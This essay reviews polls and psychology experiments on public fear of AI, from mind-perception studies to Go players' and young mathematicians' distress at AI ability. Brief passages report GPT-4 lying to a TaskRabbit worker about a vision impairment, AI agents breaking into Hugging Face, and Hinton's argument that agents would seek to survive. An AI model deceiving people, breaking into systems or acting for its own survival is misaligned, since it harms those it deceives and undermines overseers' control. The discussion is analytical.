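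Several other polls suggest that worry rose in September. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, the share of Americans who said AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since the question was first asked in March (Reuters, *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high*, 2026). But both polls came after the break-in, and the three-point rise is smaller than the roughly four-point margin of error for a difference between two such polls.

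In September, leading AI companies also called for slower development, and 69% of Americans in the Reuters poll had followed the news. A researcher had left Anthropic over fears that AI could threaten humanity's existence. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports on a poll from the same days, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared after a week of public warnings. If worry did rise in September, these warnings are at least as likely a cause as a break-in two months earlier.

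In September, Quinnipiac also asked Americans whether they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity or about AI agents doing harm on their own. Fifty-two percent chose people and 33% chose AI agents. News of the break-in had evidently not made AI agents the greater concern, though there is no earlier figure to show whether the 33% had grown.

No poll can show whether the break-in changed how much people use AI, either. Use had apparently already fallen before the public could have reacted, so a fall between spring and autumn would not necessarily be a reaction. In surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, the share of Americans who used AI almost every day fell from 22% in February and March to 16% in a survey that ran from June to 19 July, while the share who had not used it in the past month rose from 16% to 21%. Almost daily use fell from 25% to 14% among adults under 30,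 perhaps because students were on holiday, but it also fell from 17% to 11% among people over 65.

The same surveys show that opinion can change quickly for reasons that have little to do with use. In those four months, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%. It rose by 11 points among people who had not used AI in the past month and by 12 among both light and heavy users. Expectations for AI's effect on the country hardly changed. People may oppose data centres because of their electricity bills rather than fear of AI, but a similar rise among users and non-users is the pattern to expect if opinion changed because of public debate rather than use of AI.

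### When the same news divides people

Margalit and Raviv found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans in early 2023, and thought this might be one reason people were open to new information. They warned that this openness might not last, because party loyalty could start to shape opinions on AI as it had on vaccines and climate change.

There are signs that views of AI have begun to shift along party lines. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that the share of Democrats confident that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56% in late 2024 to 44% in August 2026, while the share of Republicans rose from 45% to 56%. These changes cancelled out, so the overall share stayed at about 46%. In YouGov's September poll, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

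A flat national average could therefore hide strong but opposite reactions to the news. People may also now follow their party's leaders more than the news. President Trump, a Republican, has opposed slowing down AI development, and a Republican who trusts him may worry less after reading about a break-in than a Democrat who reads the same article.

But *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that worries about AI cross party lines, and that about eight in ten adults call it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. In the Rutgers survey, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation of AI, although Republicans had become more confident in AI. Even among daily users, 48% said they were worried about AI.

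## Fear of AI as a mind unlike our own

People can be uneasy about what AI is, even if they don't expect it to do any harm. In 1963 Lee connected this unease with the image of the computer as an "awesome thinking machine". Psychologists have since split the idea of a machine mind into parts and tested which ones disturb people.

### Agency and experience

Mind perception is the tendency to credit something with a mind. Gray and Wegner (2012), in *Feeling robots and human zombies*, divide it into two dimensions. Agency is the capacity to plan, act and control oneself. Experience is the capacity to sense and feel, including pain and fear. Most people would credit a healthy adult with a lot of both, a newborn baby with a lot of experience but little agency, and a chess computer with some agency but no experience.

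Pauketat, Shank and colleagues point out in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) that other researchers have found one dimension or three. But the distinction between doing and feeling is useful here because people see a much larger gap between humans and machines in feeling than in doing. Gray and Wegner thought people are comfortable with machines that do things but find them creepy when they seem to feel.

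Masahiro Mori proposed the idea of the "uncanny valley" in 1970. He thought that people like robots more as the robots look more human, until they look almost human and suddenly become unnerving.

### Computers that feel and people who don't

In Gray and Wegner's first experiment, 120 people at subway stations and campus dining halls in Cambridge, Massachusetts, watched a 12-second video of a robot called Kaspar. Some saw its lifelike face, and others saw only the wiring at the back. They then rated how uneasy, unnerved and creeped out they felt, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). Ratings averaged 1.77 for the face and 1.32 for the wiring. People who saw the face also thought Kaspar more capable of pain and fear, but no more capable of planning.

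The face was creepier, but most people were barely disturbed by it. The experimenters knew which video each person was watching and could have influenced the answers. People who already found the face creepy may also have been more inclined to imagine feelings behind it.

The next two experiments avoided some of these problems by using written descriptions. One group of 45 people read about a supercomputer, and another group of 44 read about a man. Each person saw only one version:

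| Description | Average unease (1–5) |
|---|---|
| A computer like any other, but more powerful | 1.22 |
| A computer that plans ahead and acts independently | 1.36 |
| A computer that feels hunger, fear and other emotions | 3.27 |
| A normal man | 1.88 |
| A man who cannot plan or set goals | 1.98 |
| A man who cannot feel pain, pleasure or fear | 2.88 |

The computer with feelings scored about two points higher than the others, a very large difference. It had no face, so its appearance can't explain the result. But only about 15 people, mostly around 19, read each description. An imaginary computer may also disturb people more, or less, than one they use.

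The result for the man who can't feel suggests that people are disturbed when something breaks their expectation that humans have feelings and computers don't. In that case, the unease about machine minds could fade if people got used to machines that seem to have feelings.

In 2017 the psychologists Jan-Philipp Stein and Peter Ohler tested a similar idea in virtual reality. In their experiment, 92 people watched the same recording of two digital characters having an emotional, sympathetic conversation. Some people believed that humans controlled the characters, and others believed that computers did. Stein and Ohler also varied whether the characters supposedly followed a script or acted on their own. People found the characters eeriest when they thought they were watching AI systems acting on their own. This supports Gray and Wegner's view that a machine that seems to have feelings can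 disturb people whatever it looks like. It also suggests that the machine's independence matters, which Gray and Wegner's supercomputer experiment did not find.

The uncanny valley has other possible explanations. Wang, Cheong and colleagues, in *The Uncanny Valley Phenomenon and the Temporal Dynamics of Face Animacy Perception*, contrast Gray and Wegner's account, in which people find androids eerie because they see a mind in them, with a "dehumanization" hypothesis, in which people find them eerie because they stop seeing one. Someone might mistake an android for a person at first glance, then notice that it seems to have no mind. Gray and Wegner themselves mention that monkeys, which probably don't have theories about which things have feelings, also react to almost lifelike faces.

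Later results are also mixed. When researchers compared reactions to people and robots in various social situations, both seemed eerier the less they appeared to have a typical human mind, although this pattern was less consistent for robots. The best predictor of a robot's eeriness was that people saw no use for it. This directly links appreciation to the fear of alien minds. For example, a robot that helps an old man out of bed may be less creepy than one that only stands and smiles. But this is only a correlation, and people who find a robot creepy may be reluctant to admit that it could be useful.

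### Feeling disturbed and expecting harm

A machine can be creepy without seeming dangerous. Pauketat and colleagues measured perceived danger in four experiments with 2,702 American adults, who all read about Corion, an imaginary office assistant that does calculations and searches for information.

Some people read that Corion was autonomous, meaning that it could turn itself on, act independently and choose its own goals. In one example, a cool breeze entered the room, and Corion turned itself on, dropped its calculations and decided to read about wind and heat instead. Others read that Corion was sentient, or able to sense and feel. In this version, Corion felt intense pleasure at the breeze and stayed content long afterwards. For comparison, some people read that Corion lacked these capacities.

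They then rated statements such as "Robots/AIs may be harmful to future generations of people" on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Participants | Effect of autonomy on expected harm | Effect of sentience on expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | Higher | Not tested |
| 2 | 256 | Not tested | Higher |
| 3 | 741 | Higher | No clear change |
| 4 | 1,451 | Slightly higher | No clear change |

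Autonomy made people expect more harm in all three experiments that tested it, while sentience did so in only one of three, experiment 2. People in that experiment read only about Corion's feelings and had to guess whether it was autonomous. Those who read that it was sentient rated its autonomy 37 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 100, than those who read that it was not, so they may have expected harm because they assumed that a machine with feelings would also be autonomous. In experiments 3 and 4, everyone read about both capacities and had less need to guess, and sentience made no clear difference to the harm they expected.

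All these effects are small. In the first two experiments, expected harm rose by about half a point on the seven-point scale. Autonomy explained about 1% of the variation in expected harm in the third experiment and 0.3% in the fourth. Small effects aren't surprising, because people read about one harmless assistant and then answered questions about all robots and AI, and someone who finds Corion alarming might still think that AI in general is safe.

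Gray and Wegner's participants found a computer with feelings disturbing but hardly minded one that planned and acted independently. With Corion, expected harm depended more on autonomy. These results are compatible if feelings make a machine creepy and independence makes it seem dangerous. Creepiness would then reflect fear of alien minds, while expected danger would be closer to fear of losing control. But the two teams also described their machines differently. Gray and Wegner said their independent computer could plan and control itself, but not that it chose its own goals. No experiment here measured both creepiness and expected harm for the same machine.

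Pauketat and colleagues cite research in which perceiving a mind in AI led to happiness as well as unease, and other research in which people had mixed attitudes to robots they thought had minds. In their own experiments, autonomy and sentience each generally made people more willing to treat AI fairly and with respect. Seeing a mind in a machine can therefore make people more protective of it as well as more afraid of it.

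### How many people think AI can already feel

The Sentience Institute, an American research organisation, runs a national survey called Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS). In 2023, one in five US adults thought some AI was already sentient. That year, 69% supported a ban on developing sentient AI, and 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans.

The survey was repeated in November and December 2024 with 1,099 adults. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that 17% thought sentient AI existed, 45% thought it didn't and 38% weren't sure. Support for a ban on sentient AI was 66%. That is higher than the paper's figures of 58% for 2021 and 62% for 2023, but lower than the other 2023 figure of 69%. AIMS collected answers twice in 2023, which probably explains the two figures.

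In the survey, support for a ban grew by about four points with each wave, while the share of people who believed that sentient AI already existed stayed about the same or fell slightly after 2023. So the growing support probably doesn't come from more people thinking AI is already sentient.

Support for a ban is also a poor measure of unease. Someone might want to ban sentient AI because it could suffer, and in 2023, 71% of Americans agreed that sentient AI would deserve to be treated with respect. Others may distrust the companies that would build it. According to *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026), trust in government and in the AI industry predicts support for such policies, as do the risks people see in AI.

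The wording matters too. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* describes a May 2024 survey of 825 US adults that asked about AI with "subjective experience", defined as perceiving and feeling things from a single point of view. While 31% agreed that governments should ban such systems, 41% disagreed. When asked whether developers should never choose to build them, 41% agreed. These levels of support are far below the 66% in AIMS, although the topic is almost the same. "Sentient" may remind people of films about rebellious robots, while a definition about pleasure and pain may not. AIMS also excluded people with no opinion from its percentages.

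Even with the more neutral wording, 59% agreed that AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it, and 14% disagreed. Among 582 AI researchers who answered the same questions, 46% agreed and 25% disagreed. Most people therefore connect feeling with danger when asked directly, even though descriptions of Corion's feelings mostly didn't make people expect more harm. They may assume that a machine with feelings would also have its own aims.

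For most people this is a fear about the future. The public's median estimate of the chance that AI already had subjective experience was 5%, rising to 30% by 2034 and 60% by 2100. Most of the public also thought that AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books. If people keep that belief while AI gets better at such work, more of them may conclude that it has subjective experience.

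### Does use make AI seem more alive, and does that frighten people?

People who use chatbots more seem to see more of a mind in them. In 2024 the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming published a survey of 300 Americans, most of whom thought it at least somewhat possible that ChatGPT had experiences. More frequent users attributed more consciousness to it. Using a chatbot could cause this, since one that remembers a user's bad week can seem to care. But people who already suspect that ChatGPT has feelings may also use it more.

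In 2024 the Sentience Institute put the same AIMS survey questions to a second sample of 1,510 people recruited through the website Prolific. Of these, 64% had had a conversation with a robot or an AI system, compared with 29% of the national sample. Yet only 11% thought sentient AI already existed, compared with 17% of the national sample. They also saw less of a mind in AI and felt slightly less threatened by it, with an average threat rating of 4.47 compared with 4.72.

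Prolific users differ from the public in many other ways, including education and religion, so their answers don't show the effect of experience with AI. Pauketat and colleagues estimated the contribution of several differences between the samples. Their results imply that people with more exposure to AI products and stories saw more of a mind in AI but felt less threatened. People with more direct and indirect experiences of AI, such as talking to an AI system, reading a book on AI ethics or seeing someone abuse a robot, felt more threatened.

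The five-day experiment in *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* provides better evidence on cause and effect. Between March and June 2025, 52 people from a university in Singapore chatted with ChatGPT as a friend for at least five minutes each evening from Monday to Friday. In another week, they wrote a journal instead. *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* compared their answers at the end of each week:

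| What people rated | Scale | After chatting | After journaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| How empathetic the technology is | 0–100 | 67.8 | 51.6 |
| How alive AI seems | 1–5 | 3.28 | 3.00 |
| How humanlike AI seems | 1–5 | 3.20 | 2.98 |
| How safe people feel with AI | 1–5 | 3.49 | 3.51 |
| General attitude to AI | 1–5 | 3.37 | 3.40 |

After a week of friendly chats, ChatGPT seemed more empathetic and more alive, and both differences were statistically significant. The other three differences were not significant, and people felt just as safe with it. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people get more frightened whenever a machine seems more like a living thing.

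The experiment could have missed a small increase in fear, though. Some rough arithmetic with the Corion results gives an idea of how small it might be. In experiment 2, reading about feelings raised Corion's rating for sentience by 63 points out of 100 and expected harm by about 0.52 points on the seven-point scale. If expected harm rises in proportion, the 16-point increase in perceived empathy would raise it by only about 0.13 points:

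0.52 × 16 / 63 ≈ 0.13

An experiment with 52 people would almost certainly miss such a change. Its margin of error for how safe people felt was about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, and answers to the three safety questions weren't very consistent with each other.

The researchers also took no measurements before the first week, so journaling as well as chatting may have changed the ratings. About half the participants chatted first, and any lasting effect of the chats would have carried into their journaling week and made the two weeks look more alike. It is unclear what people had in mind when they rated whether "the system" understood them after a week of writing in Microsoft Word.

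The experiment provides no evidence that using AI makes people afraid of it by making it seem more alive. Comparing users with non-users is less informative, because people who are horrified by the idea of a machine with feelings have good reason to avoid chatbots.

### Machines that want

Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* offers one explanation of the fear: "It's not intelligence we fear, but desire." On this view, people can live with a knowledgeable machine but get scared once it seems to have wishes of its own.

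The historian Yuval Noah Harari has told a story on television about GPT-4, which couldn't solve a visual puzzle designed to keep out robots. It hired a human on the website TaskRabbit and lied that it had a vision impairment. One audience gasped. Harari left out that researchers had told GPT-4 to hire someone, provided a TaskRabbit account and given it a false name. GPT-4 still lied in the full version, but the plan came from the researchers. According to Quanta, this makes the story much less frightening. Researchers could test this by randomly giving people one version or the other and measuring their fear.

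The Corion experiments come closest to such a test, and they partly support Quanta. An assistant that chose its own goals made people expect more harm from AI. The feelings that made Gray and Wegner's supercomputer unnerving included hunger, which is also a kind of wanting, so desire may partly explain their result.

But Pauketat and colleagues couldn't test whether a machine's knowledge disturbs people, because every version of Corion could do calculations and search for information. Other research suggests that some kinds of knowledge do. In two experiments with 871 people in total, participants read about robots that could detect what was in people's minds, and they found robots that detected thoughts eerier than robots that detected emotions. A machine that knows what you are thinking can be creepy even if it doesn't want anything. Lee's respondents in 1963 were also uneasy about machines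 that could think, which is different from having desires.

### Matter that thinks

In the Los Angeles Times' *The real reason we're afraid of robots*, the psychologist Iris Berent explains the fear by how people think about minds in general. People expect objects to move only when something pushes them, but they explain other people's actions by their beliefs and goals. You would be astonished if a ball began rolling by itself, but not if a friend got up from the couch and walked to the fridge. Berent thinks that this makes everyone an intuitive dualist, meaning that people feel that mind and matter are entirely separate, even if they know that the brain does the thinking.

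AI breaks this rule because it is made of silicon and metal but behaves intelligently. According to Berent, people find this contradiction hard to bear, so instead of accepting that matter can think, they imagine the machine has an immaterial mind with a will of its own. The contradiction frightens them, and they mistake their fear for a sign that the machine is hostile. This would explain why stories about rebellious creations, such as Frankenstein's monster and the golem, a clay figure brought to life by magic, are much older than computers.

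Berent doesn't test this ingenious argument, and the experiments give it only limited support. If thinking matter were frightening in itself, Gray and Wegner's planning computer should have disturbed people more than an ordinary one. It scored 1.36 and the ordinary one 1.22, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People may have got used to computers that plan but not to computers that feel, in which case the intuition is weaker or easier to override than Berent suggests. The argument also doesn't explain why the man without feelings, who isn't an object with a mind, disturbed people almost as much as the computer with feelings. Gray and Wegner's simpler idea, that people are disturbed when someone or something breaks their expectations, covers both cases.

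An intuition that everyone shares also can't explain by itself why some people fear AI more than others. Americans are far more likely than South Koreans to be mainly concerned about AI, though both presumably expect inanimate objects to stay where they are. Berent could reply that the intuition makes the fear possible, while culture, politics and experience determine how strong it gets. That may well be true, but it would mean that most of the differences between people are caused by something other than the intuition.

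Both explanations could be partly right. Berent describes how people might imagine that a machine has a will, and Quanta describes why they would then be afraid of it. The Corion experiments support only the second step, since participants didn't have to imagine Corion's will because Pauketat and colleagues had told them about it.

### When fear of an unfamiliar mind is reasonable

Both Quanta and Berent think the fear reflects people more than AI. But explaining where a fear comes from doesn't show that it is mistaken. Fear of snakes, for example, may be partly instinctive, but some snakes are venomous. Berent admits that her argument doesn't rule out a robot rebellion.

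There is also good reason to be wary of any powerful agent whose aims you don't know. If a stranger had the keys to your house, you would want to know what they were after, even if you didn't think they were evil. You can usually guess a good deal about a human stranger, who gets tired, fears prison and probably loves someone. Such guesses may be wrong about an AI system, so its being unlike a human is a legitimate reason for caution.

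Quanta answers that today's AI systems have no aims of their own. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton disagrees. He told Quanta that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can set itself subgoals will realise that it has to survive to achieve the goals people gave it, even if nobody gives it a survival instinct.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, objects that intelligent beings don't behave like this. Someone you ask to fetch coffee doesn't gather all the world's resources to make sure that nobody can stop them. This is a good objection to the most extreme version of Hinton's argument, but not to a weaker one. A person fetching coffee does look both ways before crossing the road, because they can't bring the coffee if a bus hits them. How far an AI system would go to make sure it completes its task depends on how its developers trained it and what limits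 they set.

The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo makes a different objection. He argues that to really care about surviving, a machine would need something like a living body, which would fall apart unless the machine kept maintaining it. Such a machine would put its own existence before its user's goals. Asked to do a demanding job, it might say it was overheating and suggest waiting until tomorrow. Today's chatbots don't depend on the words they produce to keep existing, so on his account they can't have a will to live.

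Di Paolo may be right about caring, but a machine can be dangerous without it. "Wanting" can mean feeling a desire or acting in ways that bring about a result. A chess program feels no desire to win, but it still chooses moves that help it win. Mitchell herself says that an AI system with access to your bank account could do catastrophic damage even if it were only playing a role. Quanta's essay appeared in spring 2026. That July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which had the same problem whether or not the agents felt any desire to get in.

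The fear is therefore most reasonable when it is about what a system will do and whether people can stop it, which is close to fear of losing control. Unease at the idea that a machine might have feelings is harder to defend as a response to danger. Participants in the Corion experiments seem to have made roughly this distinction, since they expected more harm after reading about autonomy but mostly not after reading about feelings. Yet reading about autonomy didn't make them more willing to ban advanced AI, so they apparently didn't think one autonomous office assistant justified a new law.

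## Existential angst where AI matches human skill: Go players and mathematicians

An AI system can distress people just by being very good at something they have devoted their lives to, even if it never disobeys anyone or seems to have feelings. This is the strongest case against treating fear of AI and appreciation of it as separate, because the appreciation seems to cause the distress. A mathematician who thinks AI writes worthless proofs has no reason to feel replaced by it. Professional Go players have faced this since 2016, and mathematicians have faced it in earnest since the summer of 2026.

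### Lee Sedol's defeat and retirement

In the board game Go, players take turns placing stones to surround territory. *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that China, Japan and Korea have Go schools and star professionals, and that many people saw the game as a hallmark of human intelligence and creativity. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. The match upset Go players but also impressed them. Commentators described a few of AlphaGo's moves as beautiful and creative.

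At first, Lee Sedol didn't sound as if he had lost his purpose. He said he had felt powerless, but he also said of his defeat, "It was not the defeat of human beings" (GBH, 2016). According to Scientific American, AlphaGo made him feel he had to study Go more.

Lee Sedol retired in November 2019, aged 36. He told the news agency Yonhap that even becoming the best human player through frantic effort would no longer put him at the top, because "there is an entity that cannot be defeated" (CNN, 2019). AlphaGo had become stronger since its 2016 match against him and had beaten other leading players. Losing that match may therefore have hurt him less than realising that no human would ever beat AI again.

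Lee Se-dol's one victory over the program gave him little comfort. He told Yonhap that it was probably due to a bug. According to Blue Roof Politics' *Lee Se-dol, Go Champion, Looks Back on Defeating AI*, which describes his memoir, he felt he had cheated by playing a move designed to make the program miscalculate.

AI may not have been Lee Sedol's only reason for retiring. Gizmodo reported that he also had a dispute with the association that runs professional Go in South Korea. He gave his most dramatic account in 2024, when he told the New York Times that losing had meant "my entire world was collapsing", according to The Decoder. The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sedol* adds that he retired because he could no longer enjoy playing. His memory of the defeat may have changed after eight years, especially since he was then giving talks to prepare others for AI, but he had already made the main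 point in 2019.

His case is close to pure existential angst. AlphaGo had not taken his job, since Go programs don't enter human tournaments and he could have kept playing for prize money. It also posed no threat to him beyond beating him again.

### How other players adapted

*Post AI Go* (dhruva, 2020) quotes a 2020 essay in which the professional player Hajin Lee described a similar loss. Lee recalled that people used to compare Go players, who spent their lives seeking the perfect move, to monks, philosophers or artists. "We players felt an enormous sense of loss," she wrote, when the best way to reach the highest level turned out to be buying more powerful computer chips and letting a program play.

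In *Impact of Go AI on the Professional Go World*, a Go teacher who writes as antti (2020) replied that AI had not changed why he played. He had always tried to reach his own highest level, not the highest level possible, and he thought this was true of most players who are not among the world's best. A runner who hopes to finish a marathon in under four hours doesn't mind that cars are faster. On this view, the angst mainly affects people whose purpose depended on being the best, or on getting closer to the truth about the game than anyone before them.

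Hajin Lee also wrote that demand for lessons from professionals had plummeted. This is a form of social upheaval, and it affected different people than the kind of loss Lee Sedol felt. A teacher could lose half her pupils and still love the game as much as before.

Professional Go players began to train with AI, and Scientific American reported that human play had improved. Some admired the programs that beat them. After DeepZenGo won all seven games against three professionals, a player quoted in *Human and Smart Machine Co-Learning with Brain Computer Interface* (2018) said that AI had overturned centuries of teaching and taken Go to another level. "I am advised now instead," said one professional who used to advise Go programs.

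Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, spends most of his waking hours before a match studying the program KataGo to work out why it chooses its moves. "It's almost like an ascetic practice," he says in Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2026). Shin seems to have found in this study something like the monk-like life that Hajin Lee thought AI had ended.

Players disagree about what AI has done to style. Hajin Lee complained that everyone was imitating AI and that professionals judged each other by how well they did it. According to a 2022 study, 37.5% of Shin's moves match AI's. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often strong players chose the same moves before they had AI, since some moves are obvious to any expert. The American Go teacher Nate Morse, whom Lantz interviewed in *go lives*, thinks players learned something more general than new moves from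 watching AI, namely that they could break off almost any standard sequence early if the position elsewhere on the board justified it.

In the summer of 2026 Shin played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points. He lost the first game and won the other two, and in the second he used a long sequence he had memorised by studying KataGo. Morse found the match very exciting, although the organisers had switched off some of the program's settings for handicap games. Evidently people can still care about human Go when they know that the best human would lose to AI on equal terms.

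None of this shows how common either reaction is. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making (2020)* analysed 1.3 million moves by 357 Korean professionals, but records of moves can't show whether the players still enjoyed the game. The only evidence on that comes from interviews and essays, mostly by people with something striking to say.

### The survey of young mathematicians

In the summer of 2026, AI systems began to solve problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* describes how an AI model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim in algebra, and OpenAI then announced that an unreleased model had solved ten major open problems. Chu, a PhD student at the California Institute of Technology, saw AI as an existential threat to the mathematical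 community, Coda Story reported, though the threat here is to a way of life, not to humanity's survival. In the essay *Mathematicians need to act*, Chu wrote, "This ruined my morning," but also called one of the results quite impressive.

Three graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, published a survey of early-career mathematicians that October. According to *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), they had planned a small questionnaire for a letter to their department about the trouble AI was causing. It spread to nearly 60 universities and drew 268 anonymous responses from graduate students and postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after a PhD).

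In the survey, 69.9% of respondents said they had become less likely to continue in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months, while 9% said they had become more likely to. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) notes that most respondents were in the United States and that the survey team does not consider the sample representative, because people chose whether to take part.

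This could matter a great deal. Suppose that only 40 of every 100 young mathematicians had become less likely to stay, but that they were three and a half times as likely as the others to answer. They would then make up 70% of the respondents:

(40 × 3.5) / (40 × 3.5 + 60) = 140 / 200 = 70%

A questionnaire about the problems AI is causing could easily attract people who are troubled by it. The question also doesn't measure how far the probability fell, so someone who went from 95% sure of staying to 90% counts the same as someone who is about to leave. Although 81% had considered changing their plans because of AI, fewer than one in ten had decided to do so. Still, the survey clearly found many discouraged young mathematicians, though it can't show what share of the profession they represent.

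The mathematicians surveyed were discouraged about a tool they use. Of those who described how they used AI, 85% used it to search the literature, 68% to look for mistakes and 54% to prove specific results. More than six in ten users paid for a subscription themselves, and about 17% of all respondents spent $200 a month on the most expensive version of ChatGPT. Yet 55% disliked using AI for research and 31% liked it (Romero, 2026, *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*), and 77% felt less motivated to do research. If the same people answered both questions, at least 31% of them used AI to prove results and also felt less motivated (54 + 77 − 100).

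People may pay for a tool they dislike because they fear falling behind colleagues who have it. Heavy use is therefore a poor sign of enthusiasm in this group, and a survey of AI users would count some of the group's unhappiest members as keen adopters.

### Worry about a career and loss of purpose

Some of the survey's questions are about jobs, and others come closer to purpose:

| Topic | Answers | What it could reflect |
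|---|---|---|
| Getting a tenure-track job (one that can become permanent) | 76% expect it to be harder, 7% easier | Career |
| Research money moving to private AI companies | Nearly 70% worried | Career |
| Probability of staying in academic mathematics | Lower for 70%, higher for 9% | Either |
| AI solving a problem they were working on | 76.5% would be unhappy | Either |
| Motivation to do research | Lower for 77%, higher for 10% | Either, but closer to purpose |
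| A future spent only explaining AI's proofs | More than half would rather leave | Mostly purpose |

Several open answers are about careers. One respondent thought a university would obviously choose $2,000 of AI use for a professor over a postdoc who might cost $40,000 a year. Respondents also seem to fear other mathematicians who use AI at least as much as AI itself. One described a visitor who joined a research group at the blackboard, agreed to work on its problem without AI, and a few days later emailed the head of the group a complete proof written by AI. Respondents also said they had become reluctant to talk about unfinished work or to end a paper with ideas for future research.

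A student who loses a problem to AI after two years of work can lose both a publication that might have led to a job and the pleasure of finding the answer. The survey's question about "proof digestion", meaning explaining AI's proofs, separates these two losses more clearly. Senior mathematicians have suggested that AI could produce proofs while people turn them into clear explanations, new concepts and textbooks. Mathematicians would still have work in that future, but more than half of the respondents would rather leave the field.

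This is similar to asking what distress an illustrator would still feel if paid the full fee for drawings nobody needs. The test is imperfect because some respondents doubted that anyone would pay for proof digestion for long, or suspected that AI would learn to do it too. They might therefore have rejected the job because it was insecure as well as dull.

Their refusal is surprising, since explaining proofs ought to suit people who want to understand mathematics. Most respondents said they had chosen the field to understand a subject deeply and to create or appreciate beauty, and solving problems came third. But for one respondent, understanding comes from working through the mathematics yourself. This person compared an AI proof to a bridge that suddenly appears between two mountain peaks. Every plank is sound, but because you never climbed through the valley, you don't know why the bridge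 has to be there.

The comparison became stronger in November, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers. The proof was about 17 million lines of computer code. Software checked every line before anyone understood the argument, and mathematicians then began writing a version people could follow. Nearly everyone in the field could value the result, though someone who had hoped to find the proof could still feel robbed.

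This distress also differs from the unease in IBM's 1963 survey, which was almost absent among educated people who worked directly with computers. Many of these mathematicians use AI in their research and can judge its work better than almost anyone. If they are distressed because AI is so capable, explaining how it works won't help.

### Mathematicians who welcome the change

A reporter for Understanding AI spoke with more than 20 mathematicians in Philadelphia, from prominent professors to students about to start graduate school, and was surprised that many were optimistic. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, calls AI "a fantastic tool" for him personally at this stage of his career. He has used it to prove new theorems, write software and proofread exams. But he wants mathematicians to protect what matters in their field before AI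 destroys it.

A professor with a permanent job can enjoy AI's theorems without worrying about his next contract, and he already knows that he can do mathematics. A student who asks AI for help never finds out whether she could have solved the problem alone. Among professors and students together, appreciation of AI may therefore be negatively correlated with distress about it, even though AI's ability causes the students' distress.

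Some senior mathematicians are worried too. In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, signed a declaration about a "severe misalignment" between the technology industry and their field (Howlett, 2026, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*). They complained, among other things, that companies treated unsolved problems as mere tests for their products. Another medallist, Shing-Tung Yau, called the proof of the Riemann hypothesis a good omen, according to 凤凰网. He expects machines to supply answers while people look for the reasons behind them and decide which questions are worth asking.

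Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, argue for a similar future. They find the growth of mathematical knowledge extremely exciting but say it comes with heavy losses. They want the profession to care less about who proved something first and more about understanding, judgement and communication, and they propose that universities hire partly on the basis of talks and discussions instead of relying on papers. This would help with careers. It might also help with purpose if young mathematicians came to value understanding something without having to get there first, but people find it hard to change what they love about their work on request.

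Some reassurance depends on limits of AI that can disappear. In February 2026, the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity (2026) quoted the Fields medallist Martin Hairer as saying that mathematics was "quite 'safe'" because he had seen no language model produce a genuinely new idea. The blog warned that the state of the art could change quickly. Etingof and Gerovitch's reassurance is more durable because people can still want to understand mathematics however good machines become at it.

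### Does the wider public feel this way?

In a survey of 51,993 Americans that Anthropic commissioned in late 2025, 64% feared job loss and 56% feared that people would depend on AI for thinking. Anthropic sells AI, so it has an interest in how people see it, though these results don't make its products look good.

Neither figure measures existential angst. Fear of job loss is about social upheaval unless people also say that work gives them a purpose. Fear of dependence is closer to existential angst, but it can be purely practical. A father may worry that his daughter won't be able to write a letter when the chatbot is down, without thinking that AI makes human thought pointless. He is also worried about people losing a skill, whereas Lee Sedol was as good at Go after AlphaGo as before.

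Elon University asked more directly about purpose in its 2026 survey. Almost half of American adults doubted that people in general would keep their sense of purpose, but few AI users reported losing motivation themselves. Only a small minority of the Claude users Anthropic interviewed worried about meaning and creativity, and that category includes concern about the quality of art as well as angst. These results suggest that many people expect a widespread loss of purpose but far fewer feel it now. Even the growing pessimism of adults under 30 could come mostly from concern about jobs or the environment, or from distrust of companies.

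The public may feel less angst than champions and researchers, because most people were never the best at anything and still sing, cook and play football. Like the Go teacher, they can carry on when a machine does these things better. But many people get a sense of worth from being needed. A woman whose colleagues always brought her their difficult spreadsheets may feel a smaller version of Lee Sedol's loss when they start asking a chatbot, even if her salary stays the same.

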